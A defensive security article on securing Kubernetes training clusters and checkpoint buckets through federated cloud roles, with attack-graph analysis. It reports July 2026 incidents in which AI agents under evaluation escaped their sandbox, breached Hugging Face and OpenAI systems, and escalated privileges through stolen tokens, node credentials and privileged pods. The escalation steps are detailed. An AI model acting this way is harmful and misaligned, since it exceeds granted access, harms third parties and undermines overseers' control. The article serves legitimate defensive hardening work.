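The first condition admits 200 identities where the administrator meant to admit one. If each identity had an independent 1% chance of being compromised in a year, the chance that an intruder could use the role would rise from 1% to about 87% (1 − 0.99^200). Real compromises aren't independent, so this is only an illustration.

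The number also grows without any change to the policy. A new namespace with five accounts adds five identities. Even the second condition is risky, because someone who can create a service account in any namespace can name it `trainer`.

These conditions admit a group of service accounts only with the operator `StringLike`. With `StringEquals`, AWS treats an asterisk as an ordinary character, so the policy matches no service account and the job fails. Someone who fixes the failure by changing the operator can open the role to the whole cluster. AWS's guide suggests using `StringLike` with an asterisk to admit every account in a namespace. This is reasonable only if every workload in the namespace should have the role, including any added later.

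The length limit on trust policies is another reason people use wildcards. AWS says a policy typically has room for four trust relationships by default, or eight with an increased limit. An administrator who needs to admit several service accounts from one cluster should first try listing their exact names in a single condition, which takes less space than repeating the whole statement for each one.

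To check for these errors, the administrator can run Datadog's auditing toolkit, which lists the service accounts that can use each AWS role under either system. For each role that can reach a checkpoint bucket, the administrator should compare the number of accounts listed with the number intended. If the difference comes from a wildcard, CloudTrail can show which accounts have used the role. Those accounts need their own roles before the administrator narrows the condition, or their jobs will fail at the next token exchange.

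### One role for many jobs

A trust policy can name every service account exactly and still allow too much access, because under IRSA every pod that uses a role gets all of the role's permissions. If 20 training runs share a role that can read the whole checkpoint bucket, an intruder in any one of them can read the weights from all 20.

Separate roles are the simplest solution, but AWS limits how many roles an account can have. Pod Identity offers two ways to share a role more safely. One uses the session tags that AWS automatically attaches to the credentials. A permissions policy can refer to these tags, for example to let each job write only to a folder named after its namespace. If several clusters use the role, the policy should also check the cluster's name, since two clusters can each have a namespace called `pretrain`.

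The other way is a session policy, a set of limits that the administrator adds to an association. The job gets only the permissions that both the role and the session policy allow. In AWS's *Session policies for Amazon EKS Pod Identity*, a role can list and create buckets, but a session policy limits one service account to listing them. A test pod under that account failed to create a bucket.

AWS requires administrators to turn off session tags when they use a session policy, because of a size limit. The exchange will then fail if the role's trust policy checks those tags, as recommended above. If the bucket is in a separate AWS account, the administrator can avoid this conflict by having EKS assume a role in that account. EKS then sends the cluster, namespace and service account in the external ID, which that role's trust policy can check.

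On Azure, several service accounts can likewise share a managed identity, and each gets the identity's full access. Identity bindings would make sharing easier, since Microsoft's *Identity Binding* says they let any number of workloads use the same identity. The 20-credential limit is inconvenient, but it also caps how many workloads can use an identity by accident.

### Identities shared across clusters in Google Cloud

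All GKE clusters in one Google Cloud project use the same identity pool. If two of them have a `trainer` account in a `pretrain` namespace, Google Cloud treats both accounts as the same identity, which Google calls identity sameness.

Suppose a developer has a well-guarded production cluster and a test cluster in one project, and many researchers administer the test cluster. A permission lets the service account `trainer` in the namespace `pretrain` read the checkpoint bucket. Any of those researchers, or an intruder with the same access, could create a matching namespace and account in the test cluster and read the production weights without any access to the production cluster. The production cluster's audit log would have no record of it.

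Google recommends either putting the clusters in separate projects or giving their namespaces different names. Separate projects are safer, because different names prevent accidents but don't stop someone who can create a namespace with any name. The administrator can also restrict a permission to one cluster with an IAM condition, or grant it to a service account's unique identifier instead of its name. The identifier changes if someone deletes and recreates the account, so the job would lose access to its checkpoints.

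Old permissions can cause the same problem later. GKE keeps a project's identity pool even after someone deletes all its clusters. If the bucket permission also remains, a new cluster with the same namespace and account names will have access from the start.

Separate projects may not be enough to isolate clusters in a fleet, Google's term for a group of clusters managed together. According to Google Cloud's *About fleet Workload Identity Federation*, a fleet's identity pool can cover clusters in other projects and other clouds. An administrator who grants access through this pool has to trust everyone who can create service accounts in any of those clusters.

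### Config Connector and borrowed cloud authority

A training job may also be able to use cloud permissions that belong to another program. *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature*, by the data security company Varonis (updated August 2026), describes this problem in Google's Config Connector. The security researcher Justin O'Leary discovered the problem and named it ConfigConfusion.

Config Connector lets people manage Google Cloud through Kubernetes objects. For example, a developer submits an object that describes a storage bucket, and a controller in the cluster creates the bucket using its own Google service account, so the developer doesn't need any cloud credentials. One type of object, IAMPolicyMember, grants a cloud role to a person or program.

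The attack requires access to a namespace that Config Connector watches, permission to create IAMPolicyMember objects there, and a Config Connector account that can assign powerful roles. The intruder submits an object that grants a role to an identity they control. Kubernetes checks only whether the intruder may create the object, and Google Cloud checks only whether Config Connector may assign the role, so neither checks whether the intruder should be able to assign it. If Config Connector has broad enough permissions, the intruder can become an owner of the Google Cloud organisation.

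In a training cluster, an intruder might seek only read access to the checkpoint bucket, which they could then use from outside the cluster. Google Cloud's log would attribute the change to Config Connector's account. An investigator would need the Kubernetes audit log entry for the new object to find out who requested the change.

Google responded that Config Connector was working as designed, since the administrator chose both the controller's permissions and who could create the objects. Varonis agreed that this was technically accurate but argued that the documentation doesn't make the connection between the two choices obvious. The blog HackingPassion said that Google's setup guides include examples that grant these broad rights without warning against them.

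Google Cloud's *Asegura el acceso a los recursos con IAM*, a Spanish-language guide, warns that Kubernetes RBAC identities can manage a project's control plane through Config Connector. Google Cloud also recommends giving the tool the narrowest suitable roles in production, which reduces the damage but doesn't resolve O'Leary's main objection. As HackingPassion reports it, that objection is that Config Connector never checks whether the person making a request has the authority they are using.

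The check would be hard to add. Config Connector would have to map each Kubernetes user to a Google Cloud identity, and the tool exists partly so that users don't need one. Looking up permissions for every object would also add calls to Google Cloud each time the controller runs.

Similar controllers on other clouds carry the same risk, although Varonis found that their designs make it easier to limit. AWS has a separate controller for each service, so the one for storage doesn't need permission to change IAM roles. Azure's can use a different managed identity in each namespace. These limits depend on how administrators configure the controllers. Datadog found instructions to grant full administrator access in the documentation for some popular operators on AWS.

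An administrator who uses Config Connector should remove its ability to assign roles unless teams need it. Google Cloud's *Access control with IAM* describes using several service accounts instead of one, which can keep a training team's objects separate from the organisation's most powerful permissions. Few people and no training jobs should be able to create IAMPolicyMember or IAMPolicy objects. In the earlier ranking of service accounts, permission to create these objects should count as access to every role the controller can assign.

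### Federation compared with stored keys

The main argument for federation is that it removes keys that people can copy into code, send to colleagues or forget to revoke. Johnson, citing an AWS conference talk and a 2024 Datadog report, says attackers first got in through lost or stolen static credentials in about 66% of cloud breaches. The figure covers cloud breaches in general and may differ for training clusters, but it supports replacing stored keys first.

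Federation also makes the logs more useful. Several jobs and a researcher's laptop may all use one stored key under the same name, while the record of a federated exchange on AWS identifies at least the service account. If the administrator then finds that account in use from an unexpected address, they have fewer possible sources to investigate.

Federation doesn't protect a job's own checkpoints from an intruder inside the job. The intruder can get new credentials for as long as they stay in the pod, and the provider can't distinguish their requests from the job's. Their access therefore depends more on the role's permissions than on how the pod obtains the role.

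A badly configured federated role can be worse than a stored key. A key in one namespace's secrets is available to people and programs that can read those secrets or start pods there, while a role whose trust policy has a wildcard covering 40 namespaces can be used from any of them. The administrator should therefore check the trust policy before deleting the old key, and count the change as finished only when both are done.

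### Checklist for a checkpoint-writing role

A job that has to restart without human help needs to read and write its own checkpoints, but no others. The following AWS permissions policy allows this for a run called `run7`.

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": ["s3:GetObject", "s3:PutObject"],
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-checkpoints/run7/*"
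    },
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:ListBucket",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-checkpoints",
      "Condition": {
        "StringLike": {"s3:prefix": "run7/*"}
      }
    }
  ]
}
```

The policy doesn't allow deletion, but an intruder could still replace a checkpoint by saving another file under the same name. Versioning, a storage setting that keeps earlier copies, lets the developer recover the original. If the bucket uses an encryption key that the developer manages, the role also needs permission to use that key.

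Before a run starts, the administrator should confirm that:

1. Only that run's training pods use the service account. Notebooks, evaluation jobs and pods that run model-written code have their own accounts.
2. The trust rule contains the exact namespace and service account. On AWS it also identifies the cluster, through the issuer for IRSA or a tag for Pod Identity, and an IRSA policy checks the audience. On GKE, no untrusted cluster shares the identity pool.
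3. The role can reach only the run's own folder, and can't change the bucket's permissions or turn off versioning.
4. A separate job, with its own role, deletes old checkpoints. Training software that normally deletes them itself will get errors, so someone has to turn that feature off.
5. Credentials last no longer than necessary. For IRSA, an hour is a sensible limit for both the token and the role's sessions, provided that the job's software renews them.
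6. Earlier ways of reaching the bucket no longer work, including stored keys, old IRSA trust policies and storage permissions on the node role.
7. Few people and programs can change the trust rule or the bucket's permissions. This includes controllers such as Config Connector.

Putting the bucket in a separate AWS account makes the seventh item easier, because administrators of the cluster's account then can't change the bucket's permissions. Pod Identity supports this with a second role in the bucket's account. AWS's example gives that role full access to S3, its storage service, but the narrow policy above is enough for checkpoints.

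The tests should start with a short run that saves a checkpoint, loses a pod and resumes. The administrator should confirm in the cloud log that the job used its new role. AWS's *Diving into IAM Roles for Service Accounts* shows that software without credentials of its own can fall back to the node role, so a successful save doesn't prove that federation works. The run should also continue past the credentials' expiry, to show that the software can renew them.

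Then the administrator should try requests that ought to fail. A training pod should not be able to read another run's folder, delete a checkpoint or change the bucket's permissions. A pod under a different service account in the same namespace should not be able to get the role, and neither should a pod in another cluster with the same namespace and account names. If the pod in the other cluster gets the role, the trust rule doesn't distinguish between the clusters.

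## What recorded intrusions show about these routes

Intruders have already used many of the routes described so far. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face is the best documented, because both the company and OpenAI, whose AI agents carried it out, have published technical accounts. There is less evidence about a second intrusion that month, in OpenAI's own research environment, and about a 2025 theft from a cryptocurrency exchange. None of the three began in a training job.

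### Hugging Face: from one pod to several clusters

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some safeguards turned off. Some agents escaped their sandbox through flaws in an internal package server and reached the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions to the test. They uploaded malicious datasets there, and flaws in Hugging Face's processing software let those datasets read files and run commands in a worker pod.

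Hugging Face, the victim, published its account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. The times below come from that account, as reproduced in Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) and by Delinea, and are all on Saturday 11 July.

| Time (UTC) | What the agents obtained | What allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| 10:10 | The worker pod's service account token | Kubernetes had mounted it in the pod |
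| Before 19:53 | The node role's credentials | The pod could reach the metadata service |
| Before 19:53 | 24-hour tokens for the storage driver | The node's identity could request tokens for pods on the node |
| 19:53 | Root on nodes, eleven in all | The driver could create pods throughout the cluster, and no admission rule rejected privileged ones |
| 20:23 | 136 production keys | A single Kubernetes secret held them all |
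| 22:43 | Administrator rights on other clusters | The clusters shared one connector credential |

The first and last steps are 12 hours and 33 minutes apart, which fits OpenAI's figure of under 13 hours.

A list of permitted addresses blocked an early attempt by the agents to make the dataset software fetch the metadata service's address. But the list covered only what the software fetched on a user's behalf. Once the agents could run commands in the pod, they contacted the metadata service directly and used the node role's credentials to log in to the cluster as the node. Trinh and Nguyen (2023) had published this route more than three years earlier in *Privilege escalation in AWS Elastic Kubernetes Service*, and in August 2026 they added a note that the agent had followed exactly the same path.

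The temporary cloud credentials also worked from outside Hugging Face, where the agents used them at 17:33 to list networks, clusters and image registries. Delinea found that every destructive cloud request the agents made was a dry run and so changed nothing. The agents' own behaviour therefore limited the damage, and a different intruder might have sent real requests.

#### The storage driver's tokens

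A node's identity can't create ordinary pods, but the storage driver's service account could. The agents found the driver's pods and requested tokens for them from the API server. They then used the driver's permissions to start privileged pods with access to the node's file system, which gave them root access.

The limit on the audiences a node may request would very likely not have blocked this, as trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* concluded. Either a narrower role for the driver or an admission rule against privileged pods would have prevented this step.

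Six minutes after reaching root, the agents logged in to an internal database. They used a fixed password they had found in the worker's environment variables, so the login didn't require root. Hugging Face's logs showed that the agents read the database but didn't change it.

#### The shared connector credential

The agents used root access and the driver's tokens to read the cluster's secrets. One object contained 136 keys, including a key for the company's private network and a credential for an internal connector that gave access to many clusters. Encrypting secrets in storage doesn't prevent this, as trackr.live pointed out, because the API server decrypts them for any caller allowed to read them.

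Hugging Face had given the connector the same credential on every cluster and put its identity in `system:masters`, the group that bypasses RBAC. The agents gained cluster-admin on two clusters within one second. The security company AuthMind reported that nearly every cluster the connector served had the same setup. By this point, careful RBAC rules on those other clusters could not have stopped the agents.

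The agents also got write access to some of the company's source code. According to trackr.live, a policy on what the build system may run stopped their changes to its build scripts. OpenAI reported that the agents got the build system to run a small program that contacted an outside address, but nobody merged or released their changes.

#### The alert that paged nobody

Hugging Face's monitoring connected the signs of the attack but didn't raise the alert's severity or page the on-call team. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* counts 7,677 attacker actions on 11 July, out of roughly 17,600 in the whole campaign. The volume may make the attack look more complicated than it was, since Delinea reduced the escalation to twelve steps. Ten of these were reads, and in the other two the agents used something they had already read to obtain a new identity.

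### The agent whose node credentials weren't enough

Another agent, running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model, took node credentials from a different Hugging Face worker. It used them to log in as that node and read the node's own details and its pod. The API server rejected its attempts to list objects more widely and read secrets.

These refusals are consistent with how the node authorizer should behave, although OpenAI didn't say which control was responsible. The agents that got further had the same kind of credential, but they used it to request the storage driver's tokens, which a node may do if one of the driver's pods runs there. OpenAI didn't report whether the GPT-5.6 agent tried this, so the refusals don't prove that its node was any safer.

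The refusals still show that stolen node credentials don't automatically expose a whole cluster, and that an administrator can limit what an intruder gains by reducing the permissions of the node's infrastructure pods.

### Where the two companies' accounts differ

The companies agree on the general course of the intrusion but not on its extent.

| Question | Hugging Face's account | OpenAI's account |
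|---|---|---|
| On how many nodes did agents get root? | Eleven | At least one |
| How far did administrator access extend? | Two clusters within one second, then most of those with the same connector arrangement | One connected cluster, plus a privileged pod in another |
| How did agents get the connector credential? | From the object with 136 keys, using node root and the driver's tokens | With a compromised worker's service account token |
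| What did agents do with forged identity tokens? | Read only their own private datasets, as far as the company observed | Downloaded a 731 MB private file from a user's account |
| When did agents first run commands in a worker? | By 10:10 | 16:07 |

The node counts are compatible, because OpenAI gave only a minimum. It also reported that agents ran code on 41 workers, a different measure.

The difference over clusters matters more. OpenAI wrote that the agents used the connector to list about 54 Kubernetes destinations and obtained "administrator-equivalent, read-only inventory access". This seems to describe what the agents did with the credential, while Hugging Face described what the credential allowed. An identity in `system:masters` isn't limited to reading, so Hugging Face's account is the better guide to how much was exposed.

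The disagreement about the connector credential affects which fix would have worked. If the worker pod's own service account could read that secret, the agents didn't need the storage driver, and narrowing the driver's role would have left a shorter route open. It is unclear from OpenAI's description whether the token belonged to the worker or to another pod on its node.

OpenAI's finding on the forged tokens deserves more weight than Hugging Face's because its report is later and it has records of the agents' own actions, which Hugging Face had to reconstruct. Hugging Face told users that the only customer content accessed was challenge solutions in five datasets, according to Elastic. The 731 MB file came from a private cybersecurity benchmark, so it may be part of one of those datasets.

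No published source explains why the reported times of the first command differ by six hours. Many agents were working in parallel, and OpenAI listed only the first execution it could confirm. If OpenAI's time is right, the agents reached the connector about six and a half hours after their first command.

### Hugging Face's repairs

In its first disclosure, on 16 July, Hugging Face said it had closed the flaws in its dataset software, rebuilt the compromised nodes and replaced the affected credentials. It also introduced stricter admission controls and changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week. It later blocked all pods from reaching the metadata service, which Delinea considers the most effective change.

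Blocking access to the metadata service stops a pod from getting node credentials in the way the agents did, provided the block also covers pods with host networking. Stricter admission controls can stop privileged pods. But if the storage driver can still create pods throughout the cluster, someone with its token could start an unprivileged pod under a more powerful service account, so the driver's role also needs to be restricted. Replacing the connector credential makes the stolen copy useless, but if clusters continue to share one credential, the next theft will have the same effect.

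### OpenAI's research environment, 19 July

Six days after the Hugging Face intrusion ended, agents took over part of the environment where OpenAI runs containers for training and evaluation. OpenAI's report is the main source for what happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, covers only 26 June to 13 July.

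OpenAI gave these times, in UTC:

- **12:03:** A monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual identity-related calls by roles belonging to the package server.
- **14:43:** Agents took build-system tokens from a compromised worker's file system. With cloud credentials, they then read 956 secrets from a cloud service for storing them.
- **15:59:** Agents used a kernel flaw to get from a container to root on a node of OpenAI's managed Kubernetes service.
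- **16:35:** Agents created a privileged pod with access to its node's file system. It failed to mount a copy of a node's disk, but a second pod succeeded shortly afterwards.
- **17:37:** Responders began to stop the evaluation.

The agents also became cluster-admin that day, though OpenAI didn't give a separate time for it. They created the first privileged pod with a controller's tokens, which they had obtained through another compromised Kubernetes identity. As in the storage driver step at Hugging Face, an identity with limited use could get a token for an account that was allowed to create pods.

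In OpenAI's narrative, the agents gained root on the node, then cluster-admin, then access to tokens for OpenAI's cloud secrets service, cloud identity service and build system. The timeline, however, shows that the agents read the 956 secrets 76 minutes before they gained root on the node, so they did not need to take over that node to read them. They used cloud credentials, and a review that looked only at routes through cluster-admin would have missed this route.

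The secrets included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. The agents also used their cloud access to create public load balancers, which may have exposed part of the research environment to the internet. They took these steps in the cloud account, so the cluster's RBAC and admission rules didn't apply.

#### Five and a half hours after the alert

Responders began to stop the evaluation 5 hours and 34 minutes after the first alert, and all the later steps in the list happened in that time. The alert concerned cloud identities and didn't describe a Kubernetes attack, so its importance may not have been obvious.

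Responders had also seen earlier warnings. On 27 June they traced a scan of OpenAI's internal network to the same evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that it didn't need to stop. On 5 July responders found that someone had taken administrator control of the package server. They repaired it, and cybersecurity evaluations resumed two days later. At both companies, monitoring detected part of the activity, and the delay came from how people or software assessed the alert.

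On 20 July, responders removed six pods and 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. They also found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company, which had already replaced two of the credentials. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, describes this exchange as the moment OpenAI discovered it was responsible.

#### What OpenAI reported about checkpoints

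OpenAI mentioned model checkpoints only in describing its response. By 23 July it had shut down all workloads that used the family of research models involved and locked down the models' weights. It found another checkpoint still receiving a little traffic and shut it down on 29 July. It also moved the affected checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began changing the checkpoints' keys.

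OpenAI didn't say whether the agents could read any checkpoints, whether they did, whether the 956 secrets included credentials for checkpoint storage, or whether the cluster the agents controlled ran training jobs. It said the incident didn't affect customer data or products, but research checkpoints are neither, so these questions remain open.

Changing the keys could mean that OpenAI suspected someone had copied them. It could also have been meant to stop anyone from running the misbehaving model again, which fits better with the decision to stop all training and inference on that model. The public evidence doesn't show that the agents took weights or that they were unable to.

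#### OpenAI's repairs

OpenAI reimaged the compromised nodes and began rebuilding the cluster and its storage. It blocked the creation of internet-facing load balancers and removed the package server from the research container environment. It also put mitigations in place for the path to cluster-admin but didn't describe them.

OpenAI's longer-term plan requires untrusted model code to run in virtual machines, with separate layers of network controls around the sandbox and the cluster. OpenAI designed this for the possibility that a whole node or service is already compromised. It is also adding consistent monitoring of cloud identities and control planes.

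The plan contains little about service accounts and cloud roles beyond a general commitment to least privilege. Virtual machines would make it harder to move from a container to a node, but the agents used cloud credentials to read the 956 secrets before they had root on the node. Closing that route requires shorter-lived credentials, fewer permissions or both.

OpenAI also said that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. That judgment was made in hindsight, and on-call staff had let the evaluation continue after a different alert in June. Under a new rule that addresses this weakness more directly, OpenAI expects paged staff to pause the activity if they can't conclusively rule out a problem within 30 minutes.

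### The cryptocurrency exchange theft

Unit 42 investigated an intrusion at an unnamed cryptocurrency exchange in mid-2025 and linked it to Slow Pisces, a North Korean state-sponsored group also known as Lazarus. The attackers stole millions in cryptocurrency.

The attackers first compromised a developer's computer through a targeted phishing message. The developer had a highly privileged session open in the company's cloud account, and the attackers used it to start a pod in the production cluster. The pod exposed the token that Kubernetes had mounted in it, which belonged to a powerful service account used by the system that deployed software and managed the cluster.

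The attackers used the token to list secrets, reach workloads in several namespaces and put a backdoor in a production pod. From there they moved to the exchange's cloud systems, collected more credentials and reached the systems that handled money. Unit 42 mentioned no control that stopped any of these steps.

The intruders started with a privileged cloud session, which is more access than an intruder in a training pod would have, so the case is weak evidence about how easily someone can get out of an ordinary pod. It is better evidence that pod creation is dangerous, since permission to start one pod was enough to get the token of the most useful account available. Unit 42 gave no times, named no cloud provider and didn't fully explain how the attackers got from the cluster to the cloud, so outsiders can't check whether they used a federated role, a stored key or the node role.

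Unit 42 also described two other thefts linked to the group in 2025, including about $1.5 billion taken from the exchange Bybit. In both, the attackers stole AWS session tokens from employees. These thefts confirm that the group looks for cloud credentials, but Unit 42 doesn't describe a stolen service account token in either.

### How much Unit 42's figures can show

Unit 42 reported that Kubernetes-related attacker activity, including token theft, rose 282% in a year. The figure is based on security alerts related to token theft, which increased from 122,465 in 2024 to 467,658 in 2025.

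More than half of the 2025 alerts, 275,210, came in December. Unit 42 attributes this to React2Shell, a flaw in a popular web framework that became public on 3 December. Attackers used it to run code in containers, then collected service account tokens and cloud credentials. The result depends heavily on which months the comparison includes:

| Months compared | Alerts in 2024 | Alerts in 2025 | Increase |
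|---|---|---|---|
| January to December | 122,465 | 467,658 | 282% |
| January to November | 113,176 | 192,448 | 70% |
| February to November | 75,398 | 179,126 | 138% |

The last row also leaves out January 2024, which had an unusually high 37,778 alerts. All three comparisons show growth, but none gives a reliable rate for a typical year.

The 50 customers with the most alerts accounted for 97.6% of the total, so a change at one large company could move the overall figure. The total also includes low-severity alerts, and a failed attempt may produce as many alerts as a successful one. The total can also rise because Palo Alto Networks gains customers or improves its detection.

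The 22% figure for suspected token theft counts environments instead of alerts, so a few customers with many alerts skew it less, though it covers only companies that buy the vendor's products. Neither number measures how likely an AI developer is to have a token stolen, but both support the conclusion that attackers now routinely look for these tokens. Unit 42 found malware that checks whether it is running in Kubernetes and, if so, automatically collects the cluster's credentials.

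### Which links recurred

In all three intrusions, the attackers created a pod to extend their access and used credentials stored in the cluster or the cloud to go further. These two steps are the strongest candidates to fix first. The Hugging Face and OpenAI cases aren't fully independent, because related models carried out both, and on 19 July agents reused material that earlier agents had left behind. A step that also appears in the cryptocurrency exchange intrusion is therefore better evidence of what other attackers do than one that appears only in those two cases.

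None of the accounts describes an intruder exchanging a federated token for a cloud role, but this doesn't prove that federated roles are safe. Datadog's tests showed that the exchange works with a stolen token, and the intruders at Hugging Face and OpenAI had other cloud credentials available.

| Link | Hugging Face | OpenAI | Cryptocurrency exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a token mounted in a pod | Yes | Not reported | Yes |
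| Getting node credentials from the metadata service | Yes | Not reported | Not reported |
| Obtaining tokens for a more powerful account through another identity | Yes, for the storage driver | Yes, for a controller | Not reported |
| Creating a pod to extend access | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Getting root on a node | Yes | Yes | Not reported |
| Finding further credentials in stored secrets | Yes, 136 keys in one object | Yes, among 956 secrets | Yes, number not given |
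| Gaining cluster-admin | Yes | Yes | Broad permissions, but cluster-admin not reported |
| Using credentials from the cluster in the cloud account | Yes | Yes | Probably, but the method is not reported |
| Exchanging a federated token for a cloud role | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

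## Tracing a training job to the checkpoint bucket and the control plane

Most of the agents' attempts at Hugging Face failed, Fortune (2026) reported, but the successful ones got them from a single pod to several clusters. An administrator who closes one such route needs to know whether another still leads to the same place. One way to find out is to draw an attack graph, which adds machines, cloud roles and buckets to the earlier map of service accounts. Each link is a step from one point to another, and a path is a series of links that ends at a target.

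### An illustrative cluster with nine links

In this invented cluster, all of a developer's training runs save their checkpoints in one bucket. An intruder is in a pod that belongs to `run7` and uses the `trainer` service account. The intruder wants access to the whole bucket and the cluster-admin role, which gives control of the control plane.

| Link | From | To | Why it works in this cluster |
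|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Job | Federated role | The job exchanges its token for the role that it uses to save checkpoints |
| 2 | Federated role | Whole bucket | The role's policy covers every run's folder |
| 3 | Job | Node role | The pod can reach the metadata service |
| 4 | Node role | Whole bucket | Someone gave the node role storage access and never removed it |
| 5 | Job | Root on a node | `trainer` can create pods, and no admission rule rejects privileged ones |
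| 6 | Root on a node | Node role | Root can send requests from the node's own network |
| 7 | Root on a node | Storage driver's service account | The driver runs on every GPU node, so its token is there too |
| 8 | Storage driver's service account | Cluster-admin | The account can read all secrets, and one holds a cluster-admin token |
| 9 | Cluster-admin | Whole bucket | Cluster-admin can start a pod under any service account and so use every run's cloud role |

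Four paths lead to the bucket:

- **1-2:** The intruder uses the job's own cloud role.
- **3-4:** The intruder gets the node role from the metadata service.
- **5-6-4:** The intruder creates a privileged pod, becomes root on a node and uses the node role.
- **5-7-8-9:** The intruder becomes root, takes the storage driver's token, finds the cluster-admin token and uses other runs' cloud roles.

Only one path, 5-7-8, leads to the control plane.

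### Removing one link at a time

| Link removed | Paths left to the bucket | Paths left to the control plane |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 7 | 3 | 0 |
| 8 | 3 | 0 |
| 9 | 3 | 1 |

Removing link 5, 7 or 8 is enough to protect the control plane. Protecting the bucket requires removing at least three links, because the paths 1-2, 3-4 and 5-7-8-9 have no link in common and the administrator has to break each of them separately.

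There are 84 ways to choose three of the nine links, and ten of them close all four paths. Eight combine link 4 with link 1 or 2 and one of links 5, 7, 8 or 9. The other two combine links 3 and 5 with link 1 or 2. Link 3 works only with link 5, because an intruder with root can get the node role without going through the pod's connection to the metadata service.

### Links that have to stay

Most of those ten sets are impractical. *Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (2022), a study of similar graphs for Windows networks, points out that defenders can't block every link, and that blocking one can require an audit first. In the invented cluster, four links have to stay:

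- Without link 1, the job can't save its checkpoints.
- Link 6 exists because root controls the node's network.
- Link 7 exists because the GPU nodes need the storage driver.
- Link 9 follows from what cluster-admin is. Narrowing each run's cloud role doesn't remove it, because cluster-admin can use the roles one after another.

That leaves links 2, 3, 4, 5 and 8, and three sets that close every path: 2, 3 and 5; 2, 4 and 5; and 2, 4 and 8. The first set is the weakest because blocking the metadata address doesn't affect pods with host networking, which many training jobs use.

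### When a kernel flaw gives root

An intruder doesn't need permission to create pods if the node's kernel has a flaw that lets them escape the container, as happened at OpenAI on 19 July. In the graph, such a flaw adds a second link from the job to root. An administrator can remove that link by patching the kernel, but only after someone has found the flaw.

| Links removed | Paths to the bucket with a kernel flaw | Paths to the control plane with a kernel flaw |
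|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 and 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 2, 4 and 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, 4 and 8 | 0 | 0 |

Without the flaw, removing any one of the three sets of links leaves no path to either target. With the flaw, only removing links 2, 4 and 8 does so. Removing link 5 blocks one way of becoming root, while removing links 4 and 8 limits what an intruder can do as root.

Unnecessary Linux privileges can have the same effect as a kernel flaw. *KubeCap* (2026) describes earlier work in which attackers escaped from a container with too many privileges, then used the service accounts of over-privileged operators on the same node to create pods on other nodes. An administrator who has removed only link 5 would also be exposed to this route.

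The administrator should still remove link 5 as a fourth fix, because the nine-link graph leaves out other teams' jobs. A kernel flaw gives the intruder root on the node where their pod runs, but permission to create privileged pods can give them root on any node that will accept a new pod, including nodes that run other teams' training jobs. They could take those jobs' tokens and read one run's folder after another, even though no single role covers the whole bucket.

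### Which fix comes first

The bucket stays exposed until the third fix is in place, which may take weeks if one of the fixes depends on a vendor, so the order of the fixes matters. Suppose the administrator gives each link an independent 50% chance of working in practice. An intruder who tries only path 1-2 would reach the bucket 25% of the time, but one who tries every path would succeed 51% of the time.

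| First fix | Chance that at least one path to the bucket works |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| Remove link 4 | 30% |
| Remove link 2 | 35% |
| Remove link 3 | 38% |
| Remove link 5 | 44% |
| Remove link 8 | 48% |

Link 4 is the best place to start. Link 2 should come next, which brings the chance down to 6%. Link 8 then closes the last path. The percentages are invented, but link 4 is still the best first choice if each link has a 95% chance of working.

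Two fixes are not enough, however. Guo, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs*, assume for illustration that each step of an attack fails 5% of the time. At that rate, an intruder would complete the remaining four-step path 81% of the time. Hugging Face's experience also suggests that long paths protect less than they used to. According to Fortune, the company said that AI agents increase the number of paths an attacker can test and "the speed at which failed paths can be replaced".

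Link 8 should move to the front of the order if the control plane matters more than the bucket, for instance because the cluster also serves customers. It should also move if the fix is just to delete an unused old token, since this could take only an afternoon.

Choosing the best single link each time happens to work in this example, but it can fail. Guo and colleagues give a counterexample that translates easily to a training cluster. Three jobs can each reach the same storage driver's account, which can read two secrets, each with its own cluster-admin token. The administrator has time for two fixes. Deleting one secret blocks none of the jobs, because the other secret still works, so the best first step seems to be to cut off one job. The same reasoning leads to cutting off a second job, which leaves the third with a path, whereas deleting both secrets would have blocked all three.

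Even on a large graph, a computer can quickly find the smallest set of links whose removal cuts off one starting point from one target. If the administrator weights each link by how undesirable its removal would be, the computer can instead find the set with the lowest total weight. Links that have to stay get a prohibitively high weight. Choosing how to use a limited number of fixes is harder when there are many possible starting points and no way to close every path. Guo and colleagues proved that this problem is computationally hard even if all the paths are short.

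### What the job can still read

After the administrator removes links 2, 4, 5 and 8, the job can still read `run7`'s own checkpoints, so an intruder in the job can still steal that model. A write-only role, which can save checkpoints but not download them, would seem to prevent that theft.

Something has to read the latest checkpoint whenever the run restarts, which can happen several times a day in a large run. A separate restore program could do this under its own role and copy the checkpoint to a disk that the training pods can read. But an intruder in a pod could read the copy when it arrived, and could crash the pod to force a restart. The restore program would also add another account with access to the weights, and the run couldn't resume if the program broke.

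A write-only role therefore offers a large pre-training run little protection for the trouble it causes. It makes more sense for jobs that never resume from their own output, such as converting finished weights to another format or a fine-tuning run short enough to restart from the beginning.

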